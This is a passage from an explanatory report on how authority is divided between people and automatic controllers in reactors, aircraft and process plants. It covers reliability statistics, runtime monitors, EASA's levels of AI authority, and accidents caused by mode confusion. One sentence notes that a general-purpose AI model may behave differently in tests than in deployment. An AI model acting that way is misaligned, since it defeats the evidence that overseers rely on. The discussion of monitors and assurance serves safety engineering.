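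Locking operators out entirely would create a different hazard. Emergency cooling can start by mistake in a reactor that is working normally, and somebody then has to stop it before it overfills the system. After the accident, the NRC still let operators overrule the protection system and stop the pumps, but at plants of this type they first needed measurements showing that the water in the reactor was well below its boiling point.

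The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 tested the principle that a person has the final say. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at the same altitude. An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone across two workstations, noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft, which coordinate with each other, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed the system and the Tupolev's crew followed the air traffic controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

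Each crew had final authority over its own aircraft, but safety depended on the two crews choosing compatible actions. German investigators found that the rules on collision-avoidance instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. Giving priority to either the collision-avoidance systems or the air traffic controller would have worked if both crews had known which to follow. The systems were the better choice for the last half-minute because they exchanged data directly, while the controller's radar picture updated more slowly and he did not know what instructions the systems had issued. International rules now require pilots to follow the system's instruction even when it conflicts with one from air traffic control.

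Both accidents suggest that priority should depend more on the situation than on whether a person or a machine gives the command. Someone has to set that priority in advance for each kind of conflict, using the same questions about speed, consequences and information. It is safer to give people freedom to add protection than to remove it, because a needless reactor shutdown costs money, whereas stopping emergency cooling at the wrong moment can destroy the core.

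### Plants that need no operator to limit an accident

US law now includes a class of reactor whose safety case gives the operator no role during an accident. The NRC finished its new licensing rules, Part 53, in 2026. They are optional for applicants and took effect on 29 April, as the law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. In the text on the government's eCFR website, *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides plants into interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities, which need their operators to help limit an accident, and self-reliant-mitigation facilities, which do not.

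A plant is in the first class unless the NRC finds that it meets all five criteria in the eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. Three of them require the plant to meet its safety limits, get through every analysed event and perform every safety function without credited human actions, meaning those the safety analysis relies on. Another requires that the plant not need any important human action as a second line of defence.

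The remaining criterion is that the plant's response must rely only on features that no credible operator error, whether an action or an omission, can disable. The plant must also have no credible need for manual operation when equipment fails. The emergency cooling at Three Mile Island would not have met this criterion, because operators could and did turn it down.

The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires even self-reliant plants to have enough licensed staff to monitor fuelled reactors continually. Operators in both classes must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are working. Applicants in both classes must also submit a function allocation that assigns each safety function to people, automation, active or passive equipment, or inherent characteristics. So the operator of a self-reliant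 plant can always add protection by shutting the reactor down, but the plant must be safe even if the operator does nothing or makes a mistake.

Part 53 lets reactors adjust their output automatically in response to demands from the electricity grid, as long as a person or system can immediately refuse a demand that threatens safety. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* accepts an operator, an automated control system or a protection system with cautious limits for this job. In an emergency, though, only a person can approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions. The rule allows this when public safety needs immediate action and no permitted action would give equivalent protection.

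NRC reviewers now adjust how closely they examine the human factors of a design. The agency's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) directs them to the parts of a plant where human actions matter most to safety and are hardest to perform. It anticipates reactors with no traditional control room and few or no operators on site.

The NRC has also published a report on remote operation of such plants, dated 13 April 2026, and one on autonomous operation, dated 1 May 2026 (*Research Information Letters*, 2026). A third, on function allocation, still had no date in late August. According to Morrow and Hughes Green, the remote operation report identifies the main human factors challenges, while the autonomous operation report defines autonomy and examines where higher levels of it call for new review guidance. Both are groundwork for guidance, so they do not settle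 how much autonomy the NRC will accept.

Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues distinguish remote operation from remote monitoring in an earlier paper from the same research programme, *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*. They define remote operation as command and control of a reactor from outside the site boundary, and remote monitoring as only watching plant data from elsewhere. The distinction is less clear when an engineer at the monitoring centre recommends cycling a valve, or a supervisor there tells the local crew to raise power, because the decision may have been made off site even though nobody there touched a control.

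Hughes Green and colleagues also distinguish autonomy, a system's ability to achieve some end without direct human action, from automation, a device that may provide that ability. By this definition, a reactor that cools itself through natural circulation has some autonomy without any software, while a remotely operated reactor might have very little and depend on its distant crew for everything.

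Remote operation can also create conflict between two groups of people. In one arrangement, a remote centre normally runs the reactor and a complete local control room can take over. Hughes Green and colleagues note that such a plant needs reliable communications and a way to establish and verify who has control. Another arrangement has no full control room on site, perhaps only an emergency shutdown panel. The designer has to decide what that panel can do when the link to the remote centre fails.

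Remote operation may soon be tested on MARVEL, a small reactor under construction at Idaho National Laboratory. *Remote Operation Feasibility of the MARVEL Microreactor* (Oncken and Eggers, 2026) assessed the reactor's suitability for remote operation. GE Vernova Hitachi, a reactor company, proposes to demonstrate it as one of the reactor's first experiments.

### Taking a fighter away from its pilot

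The US Air Force has given its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, authority that most pilots would be reluctant to give up. The system takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. Such crashes happen when pilots lose their sense of which way is up or black out under the forces of a hard turn. Earlier warning systems did not solve the problem because they needed a pilot who could hear the warning, believe it and respond correctly, which an unconscious pilot cannot do however much time the warning allows.

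*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the three principles behind the design of Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Ranking the system's purpose last makes sense because pilots can switch it off. If it interfered with their flying, they would probably leave it off, and it could not save them.

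To meet the second principle, engineers had to learn what pilots considered interference. Test pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Earlier attempts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but the researchers found that time worked better. Their term "nuisance budget" means the time between the moment an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment it can still succeed.

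A rough calculation shows how narrow this margin is. Suppose a fighter is flying at 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, losing 125 metres of height every second. Auto GCAS levels the wings and pulls up at 5 G, five times the force of gravity. About one G of that only holds the aircraft up, which leaves four to bend its path. The radius of the curve is v²/4g, or roughly 1,600 metres, so the aircraft loses 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°), about 210 metres, before it is level. With a nuisance budget of 1.5 seconds (an invented figure), the system must begin the manoeuvre below about 400 metres to avoid annoying the pilot and above about 210 metres to avoid hitting the ground. A real system must also allow for rolling upright, uneven terrain and errors in its map.

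Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted Auto GCAS. The most important reason was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots had also seen it work reliably in flight tests, and they found the manoeuvre familiar because their training had taught them the same wings-level 5 G pull-up. They could also anticipate when the system would act, because a pair of arrowheads on the head-up display move together as the aircraft approaches the point of recovery.

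Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots might use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can safely fly, and so take greater risks than before. They had no data on whether this happens. Their evidence about trust is also limited to what test pilots recalled in interviews. Test pilots see far more of a system's workings than squadron pilots do, and some of those interviewed had helped to shape this one.

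Auto GCAS's record in service is stronger evidence that its benefits justified its authority. It entered service on F-16s in 2014, and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credited it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft by the time of a confirmed save in July 2020. The total is probably higher now. AFRL does not report how often the system intervened needlessly, which would best test the nuisance requirement. In one respect, Auto GCAS works like a runtime monitor, a simple checked program that engineers add to complex software and that takes over only near a limit. In this case, the monitor oversees a pilot instead of software.

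Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, gives a controller authority for much longer. It chooses an airport, flies there, makes radio announcements, lands and stops. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot seems unable to fly. Garmin confirmed that it was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in Colorado.

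Early reports described the landing as the rescue of an incapacitated pilot, which matched the aircraft's automated radio messages. Buffalo River Aviation, which ran the aircraft, said instead that Autoland had engaged automatically after the cabin lost pressure. According to the company, the two pilots, the only people on board, had put on their oxygen masks and were conscious throughout. Autoland's veto rule allowed them to take back control, but they chose to leave the system on because of icing, cloud and mountains. The landing shows that Autoland can bring an aircraft down safely in a real emergency, but the system has not yet been demonstrated in the case its designers built it for, when nobody on board is able to fly.

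## Gathering evidence that the controller will behave as predicted

Autoland's first emergency landing was a single success, which by the usual statistical standard rules out only a failure probability above 95 percent. Engineers need much more evidence than that to decide whether a controller should have its authority. Some of their evidence concerns how people specified, wrote and checked the controller, and some comes from tests and service. The rest concerns limits that other equipment enforces on the machine, whatever the controller computes.

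The automation company Yokogawa (2022) describes a field test in Japan in which a learned controller spent 35 consecutive days (840 hours) running a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had previously set the column's valves by hand because conventional controllers could not do the job. The new controller used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a score, and was trained on a simulator of the plant. Yokogawa and the plant's owner, JSR, then checked its commands against past operating data and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with them. The plant's existing interlocks stayed in place during the run. Yokogawa reports that the products met their specifications and that the controller needed "basically" no human intervention.

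### How engineers built the controller

Two standards shape most evidence about development. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets five levels according to the harm a failure could do, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would not affect safety. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 starts at one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the lowest rate that HSE accepts for an ordinary control system. SIL 4 starts at one in 100 million hours.

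Higher levels require more checking and more independence between the people who write the software and those who check it. Under DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. They also trace code back to requirements, so that no unexplained function remains. At Level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If the water tank's software closes the inlet when the level is high and the outlet pump has stopped, this takes three test cases: both conditions true, only the level high, and only the pump stopped.

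This work finds mistakes, but nobody can reliably convert it into a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage of DO-178C that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what building to a particular safety integrity level (SIL) shows about the finished system.

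Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how little a good track record proves in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered a development method that has succeeded on all n of its projects. If the projects are independent trials and the assessor starts with no other knowledge, the expected chance of success on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, so the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target.

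They later suggested that good development practice makes it more likely that software has no serious faults, but does not show that software with faults will fail only once in a billion hours.

Mathematical proof can go further and establish that a program matches its specification. Littlewood and Strigini expected that better tools would reduce errors in proofs, but a proof still relies on a description of the machine and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For example, a proof that the tank's inlet always closes when the level passes 90 percent assumes that the sensor measures the level correctly.

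### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each trial. Its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If a controller completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure probability is the value p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. If the true probability were higher than p, a clean run of n trials would happen less than 1 time in 20. For large n, p is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. At 95 percent confidence, it takes 299 clean trials to show that a controller fails less than 1 time in 100, and 2,995 to show that it fails less than 1 time in 1,000. If one trial fails, the first figure rises to 473 trials in total.

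For a controller that runs continuously, the upper bound on the failure rate after t clean hours is about 3/t:

| Running time without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 840 hours (35 days) | One in 280 hours |
| 8,760 hours (1 year) | One in 2,900 hours |
| 300,000 hours (34 years) | One in 100,000 hours |
| 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | One in a billion hours |

Even if "basically" no intervention means none at all, the 35-day run shows only that the controller's failure rate is below about one every 280 hours, or about 12 days.

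Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system that has run without failure is likely to keep doing so. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, the chance of a further t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After its 35 days without failure, the controller in Japan would have had an even chance of lasting another 35 days and a 9 percent chance of lasting a further year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it went on to control the column for almost a year, after which ENEOS Materials, which by then ran the plant, formally adopted it. The 9 percent figure was too pessimistic for people who had already checked the controller on a simulator and on plant data, but they would have had to use those checks to justify any higher figure.

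These calculations depend on three assumptions:

- **The trials are independent.** A rainstorm that lasts six hours tests the controller's response to one storm, not to six.
- **The software stays the same.** A repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so in principle the count restarts after every change.
- **The conditions match those of future use.** The 35-day run took place in January and February. Weather was one of the column's main disturbances, and a winter run contains no summer heat. The later run was valuable largely because it covered more seasons.

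### Why testing cannot reach the lowest failure rates

Airliner designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. This target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even if a critical system just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

No test programme can confirm such a rate directly. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. On average, the first failure would appear after 10 billion hours of testing, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

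Fixing faults as they appear does not bring the failure rate down to the target in any practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli took data from six experimental programs, fitted a trend to how the failure rate fell with each repair, and assumed the trend would continue. For one program, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

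Further testing brings diminishing gains in reliability because testing finds the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, almost 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.6 times as long. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

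Fast simulation helps, particularly for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that software handling one input a day could reach the target after 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, and testers must also work out whether each answer is correct. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are right. For example, if a simulated tank fills more slowly than the real one, a controller that would flood the real tank can pass a million tests.

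Engineers have also tried running two separately written programs side by side. If each failed on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures were independent, both would fail on only 1 in a million. The real gain is much smaller because an input that one team found difficult was probably difficult for the other. Combining test results with a good development record also strengthens a claim of reliability, but neither method does so by the several orders of magnitude that the strictest requirements demand.

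Some engineers concluded that probabilities are useless for design faults. Others used the same argument to defend DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, for certifying software without probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both positions, because deciding which practices lead to fewer accidents itself requires reasoning about probability. They also said they had not set a universal limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Systems range from a reactor's protection system, which may need only a few lines of code, to air traffic control, which relies on huge networks of interacting software.

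### Writing down the operating envelope

Test results apply only to certain conditions, so engineers have to record them. The operating envelope is the stated range of conditions in which a controller is allowed and expected to work. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability must be explicit because no system is dependable under all conditions.

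For the water tank, the envelope might be a level between 20 and 90 percent, an inflow of up to 50 litres a second, a running outlet pump, and two level sensors that agree to within 2 percentage points. Each condition needs a way to detect when the plant no longer meets it and a planned response, such as an alarm and a return to manual control. If nobody can measure a condition, such as "normal operation", the operator gets no warning when the evidence no longer applies.

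Trials across a whole operating envelope can still provide little evidence about rare conditions. Suppose the controller passes all 299 trials, of which 15 are start-ups. The upper bound on its failure probability is 1 percent for the full mix of conditions but 18 percent for start-ups alone. An operator who needs to rely on the controller during start-up would need 299 successful start-ups to get the same 1 percent bound.

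### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor, the simple program that takes over near a limit, reduces how much anyone needs to know about the complex controller.

Suppose the level in the tank must never pass 90 percent. With the inlet fully open, the level rises by at most 0.25 points a second. The inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close, and the sensor may be wrong by 1 point. (All these numbers are invented.) Once a second, the following happens:

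1. The complex controller proposes a valve command.
2. The monitor works out the worst result of accepting it. The level could rise by 0.25 points before the next check and by another 2.5 while the valve closes, since the average flow during closing is half the maximum. With the sensor error, the total is 3.75 points.
3. If the sensor reads 86.25 percent or less, the level can't pass 90, so the monitor sends the proposed command to the valve.
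4. If the reading is higher, a backup controller closes the inlet. It keeps control until the level has fallen to 80 percent, so that the two controllers don't alternate every second.

The monitor has to act before the machine reaches a limit, because a violation can become unavoidable before it happens. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet crashed but cannot brake in time. The paper therefore defines the safe states as those from which the backup can still keep the machine within its limits. Some monitors calculate the boundary of these states in advance, as in the tank, while others simulate the backup's response as they run. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a monitor of the second type that finds the longest time the main controller could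 continue before a safe switch to the backup. It lets the main controller act only if that time is greater than zero.

The safety claim for the tank now rests on the maximum inflow, the valve's closing time, the sensor's accuracy, and a few lines of code that the complex controller cannot bypass, so an assessor no longer has to predict what that controller will compute. Hobbs and colleagues note that checking these four things gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when they change the controller.

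The backup can be much less capable than the controller it replaces, because it only has to keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point about controllers built on large general-purpose models. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's envelope.

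A monitor also makes the statistics more manageable. Suppose a clean 840-hour run shows that the controller pushes the tank to the monitor's threshold less than once in 280 hours. Suppose also that the monitor and backup pass 2,995 tests, which shows that they fail less than 1 time in 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the level passes 90 percent less than once in 280,000 hours. Showing the same for the controller alone would take about 840,000 clean hours, or 96 years. (The combined figure is cautious. If the level really passed 90 percent once in 280,000 hours, the chance of getting both clean results would be at most about 0.25 percent.)

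Engineers normally verify the backup controller before it goes into service, but *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this step. In one case study, the checks provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the neural networks controlling the aircraft occasionally issued unsafe commands.

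### Where a monitor fails

A monitor's guarantee holds only if the numbers it is based on are accurate. If the tank's inlet valve sticks and takes 60 seconds to close, the level can rise by 7.5 points during closing instead of 2.5. The monitor then switches too late, and the level can reach 95 percent even though the monitor's code is correct. Slow computation or a delayed signal has a similar effect. The tank would therefore still need its independent float switch, with a separate shut-off valve.

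The limit itself can be incomplete. Closing the inlet prevents an overflow, but if it stays closed too long, the tank empties and the outlet pump runs dry. Much of the design of Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system for fighter jets, dealt with such side effects. Hobbs and colleagues list, among other requirements, that the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

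Faults that affect both the controller and the monitor are especially dangerous because they invalidate the multiplication in the 280,000-hour estimate. A monitor or trip that shares the controller's level sensor cannot detect that the sensor has stuck. For this reason, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends layers of protection with partly independent evidence.

Wider margins guard against late switching but cause more unnecessary interventions. The 1.5-second nuisance budget assumed in the earlier dive calculation came from Auto GCAS test flights. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a lift, by contrast, doors that reopen needlessly are a minor inconvenience, worth accepting so that they never close on a passenger. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore recommends that developers report a monitor's delay, its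 false alarms and how often recovery succeeds, as well as whether it prevents violations.

A monitor also does little to make the controller predictable within the monitor's limits. The tank's controller could swing the level between 30 and 85 percent every few minutes without triggering an intervention. The tank would be safe from overflowing, but the operator could not plan around the swings.

### When the controller has learned from data

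Development evidence is weakened most when a controller has learned its behaviour. A neural network, a common form of learned controller, multiplies and adds numbers set by training, so no line of its code corresponds to a requirement such as "close the inlet when the level is high". A single test may run almost all of the code, so running every line provides very little evidence that the controller will behave as predicted. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) concludes that existing standards such as DO-178 are insufficient because they are written for development driven by requirements rather than data.

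The same statistics apply to tests of a neural network. If a network passes 299 independent trials without a failure, its failure probability in those conditions is below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. It is harder to know whether the conditions have stayed the same. A conventional level controller responds only to the inputs its designers chose, whereas a network that reads the level from a camera image may also respond to glare, dirt or a new coat of paint. Retraining can change the network's behaviour in all conditions, so even a small update weakens earlier test results. A general-purpose AI model may also behave differently in tests than in use.

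Proof can cover some of what testing misses. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that no finite set of tests can certify a network over a large range of inputs. It describes Reluplex, a program that proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each proof covers every input in a stated range, which could be more situations than anyone could test, but it covers only the property that someone specified.

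Runtime monitors suit learned controllers because a monitor's guarantee does not depend on how the controller reaches its output. That advantage shrinks if the monitor relies on learned software for its inputs, because the safety claim then depends partly on a learned component again. A level sensor is simple enough to check thoroughly, but a drone's monitor may need a neural network to recognise obstacles.

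### EASA's framework for AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, is developing an alternative to the evidence that learned systems cannot provide. Its framework starts with how much authority the AI has. EASA (2026) describes four levels of authority in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* gives their subdivisions. The diversion example in the table is invented.

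| Level | What the AI does | Example: diverting to another airport |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user contact or link to a decision | Processes weather data in the background |
| 1A | Assists a person | Shows which airports are in range |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Recommends an airport |
| 2A | Acts under oversight, in cooperation with a person | Flies to the airport the pilot wants |
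| 2B | Acts under oversight, in collaboration with a person | Works out the diversion with the pilot and shares the tasks |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Chooses an airport and flies there while someone on the ground can step in |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Does the same with nobody able to step in |

The system's authority affects how much evidence an applicant needs. So does the harm a failure could do, as with conventional systems. A Level 1 system that only gives advice could therefore need strong evidence if following bad advice might cause a crash.

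Applicants must also define an operational domain, which is EASA's version of the operating envelope. The data for training, validation and testing must represent the conditions in that domain. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) explains that the learned component has its own operational design domain. For a system that finds runways with a camera, the operational domain might be daylight approaches with at least 5 kilometres of visibility. The component's domain would describe these conditions in terms of brightness, contrast and the size of the runway in the image.

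*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, describes this pair of domains as a substitute for traceability. An assessor who cannot trace an output to a requirement can at least check that it occurred in conditions the system was meant to handle. This check provides much weaker assurance than traceability, because a network can still be wrong inside its domain.

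EASA's method for gathering the rest of the evidence is called learning assurance. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements and design down one side and checks against them up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, applicants must verify the model against a formal specification and show that it is stable across its whole domain, including unusual cases. They must also give a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the model may perform on new data than on its training data. Like the 3/n rule, this bound normally assumes that the new data come from the same conditions as the old.

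For now, EASA does not allow a certified system to keep learning in operation. Developers must retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change, and its performance in service is monitored for decline. EASA also plans to set an initial limit on how critical the functions performed by AI can be.

None of this was binding in late 2026. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and AI that learns from data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal is to connect them to existing aviation law. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. According to EASA's announcement, the paper adds coverage of Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. *Dependable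 AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that ED-324, a separate industry standard for machine learning in aviation, was still a draft in October and was due to be published on 31 December 2026.

Proposed Issue 03 also contains ideas that would change how much evidence an applicant needs. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an AI that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. At Level 3, an independent technical system could take over some of the human oversight. That system would need strong evidence of its own, for the same reasons a runtime monitor does.

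The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work at its current maturity. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable. EASA's proposals would require explanations suited to the user, but they do not rule out AI that acts on its own. The two disagree partly about whether limits and monitoring can substitute for understanding how a system reaches its decisions.

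### Leaving the safety claim with conventional systems

In nuclear power, some researchers would base the safety claim on conventional safety systems, so that they don't have to prove the AI is safe. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) discusses a learned controller that held the level of a tank at a chemical plant where a PID controller could not be used. Bye would confine a similar controller in a nuclear plant to a limited set of inputs and outputs. Engineers could then test it for that task to find out what can go wrong and how likely it is. If the controller failed, the conventional safety systems would deal with the consequences.

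This arrangement greatly reduces how much must be proved about the AI. Bye notes that AI developers may be pleased with correct answers 94 percent of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating such a rate directly would take about 3 million trials without a failure. He also distinguishes learned controllers that always give the same output for the same input, which engineers can treat much like other software, from large language models, which can produce made-up answers. He does not think the emergency shutdown systems themselves are ready for AI, since the industry has been sceptical even of conventional digital equipment there.

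Bye's paper argues for a way to analyse such plants but does not test one, and he identifies a weak point in the argument, which is that confinement can fail through links nobody noticed. An AI tool used for maintenance or design has no direct connection to the valves, but its mistakes can leave a hidden fault in the protective equipment. If the same tool helped tune the tank's controller and choose the trip point, one error could defeat both.

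## Showing operators what the controller is doing and will do next

Tests and runtime monitors can show that a controller will stay within its limits, but the operator still has to know what it is doing at any given moment. A display should let the operator answer five questions. The answers below are for the water tank, at a time when the optimising controller has raised the setpoint to build up a reserve:

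- **Which mode is active?** The optimising controller is choosing the setpoint, and the PID controller is moving the valve.
- **What is the target?** A level of 70 percent.
- **What happens next?** The level stays at 70 percent until evening, when the setpoint returns to 60.
- **How close is a limit?** The level is 20 points below the trip, and the valve is already 85 percent open.
- **Has anything failed?** No. Both level sensors agree, and the valve is where the controller commanded it to be.

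Researchers call automation transparent when its display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Showing why may matter a good deal, since the rail signallers who rarely intervened were the ones who said they understood their system's decisions.

### The faceplate of a control loop

Control-room software gives each loop a small window called a faceplate, which replaces the needle and knob of the old panel. The faceplate usually shows the measured value, the setpoint, the output and the mode. Besides manual and automatic, many loops have a cascade mode, in which another controller supplies the setpoint.

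Say the tank's faceplate shows a level of 60 percent, a setpoint of 60 percent, an output of 70 percent and automatic mode. An operator who looks only at the level will see nothing wrong, because it matches the setpoint. But suppose the output was 50 percent yesterday, when the plant was using the same amount of water. If the fully open valve admits 50 litres a second and the flow is proportional to the opening, the inflow has risen from 25 to 35 litres a second. The extra 10 litres a second must be leaving the tank, perhaps through a leak.

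The controller has hidden the leak by compensating for it. This has used up part of its reserve, so it can make up only another 15 litres a second before the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, lists this kind of camouflage among the "systemic" failures of automation, which can occur even when every part of the automatic system works as designed.

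The output on a faceplate is only the controller's command to the valve. If the command is 70 percent and the valve sticks at 40, the faceplate will still show 70 unless the valve has its own position sensor. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators because it, too, showed only the command.

With a faceplate, the operator must also work out what will happen next. This is fairly easy for a PID loop but much harder for an optimising controller that weighs dozens of flows and temperatures. A model predictive controller has already computed a forecast, so a display can draw the planned setpoints and the expected level to the right of the present moment. But the controller revises its plan at every step, so the line shows only what it will do if conditions develop as forecast.

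### The flight mode annunciator

Airline pilots check the automation's mode on the flight mode annunciator, a strip of text along the top of the main flight display. On an Airbus A320, active modes appear in green, and armed modes, which are waiting to take over, appear in blue underneath. A white box surrounds each new mode for ten seconds.

Suppose the pilots have set a target altitude of 10,000 feet and the autopilot is climbing towards it:

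| Stage | Thrust mode | Active vertical mode | Armed vertical mode | What holds the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | THR CLB | OP CLB | ALT | The angle of the nose |
| Levelling off | SPEED | ALT* | None | Engine thrust |
| Level at 10,000 feet | SPEED | ALT | None | Engine thrust |

When the aircraft levels off from a climb, it changes how it controls its speed without any action by the pilots. During the climb, the engines run at a fixed climb power, and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. As the level-off begins, the autopilot starts using the nose to capture the altitude, so the autothrottle takes over control of the speed.

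The annunciator shows the current modes and the armed mode, which is the one that comes next. Pilots read the targets and limits from the speed and altitude scales below it. The annunciator does not show why a mode changes, so pilots have to know the rules that link one mode to the next.

### How mode confusion arises

Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the controller is in one mode but it is in another. The operator may then take an action that would be correct in the assumed mode but is dangerous in the actual one.

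Automatic mode changes are a common reason operators lose track of what the controller is doing. On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco, and the pilot selected flight level change mode to descend faster. That mode flies towards the altitude set on the control panel, which was 3,000 feet in case the landing had to be abandoned. The aircraft was already below that altitude, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not move the levers or control speed.

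The pilot expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft from flying too slowly, but the speed fell to about 103 knots, against a target of 137, and the aircraft struck the seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The annunciator had correctly displayed HOLD, but US investigators found that none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The word may not have helped, since a pilot could take it to mean that the autothrottle was holding the speed. The investigators also criticised the complexity of the automation and how Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described it.

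A control with several meanings can also confuse operators. On early A320s, pilots used the same knob to set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent. Dialling in 33 meant 3.3 degrees in one mode and 3,300 feet a minute in the other, and the display showed "-3.3" or "-33". At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 880 feet a minute, so a pilot who meant to set the angle but was in the rate mode would descend almost four times too fast.

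An Air Inter A320 descended at about that rate into a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. French investigators could not prove why the crew commanded such a steep descent, but considered confusion between the two modes a likely explanation. Airbus later changed the display to show the rate of descent with four digits, which makes it harder to mistake for an angle.

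A panel may also show what somebody selected instead of what the controller is doing. If an operator turns a switch to "auto" and the level sensor then fails, many controllers change to manual mode and freeze the output, but the switch still points to "auto". Pilots likewise learn to confirm a mode on the annunciator, because pressing the button only requests it.

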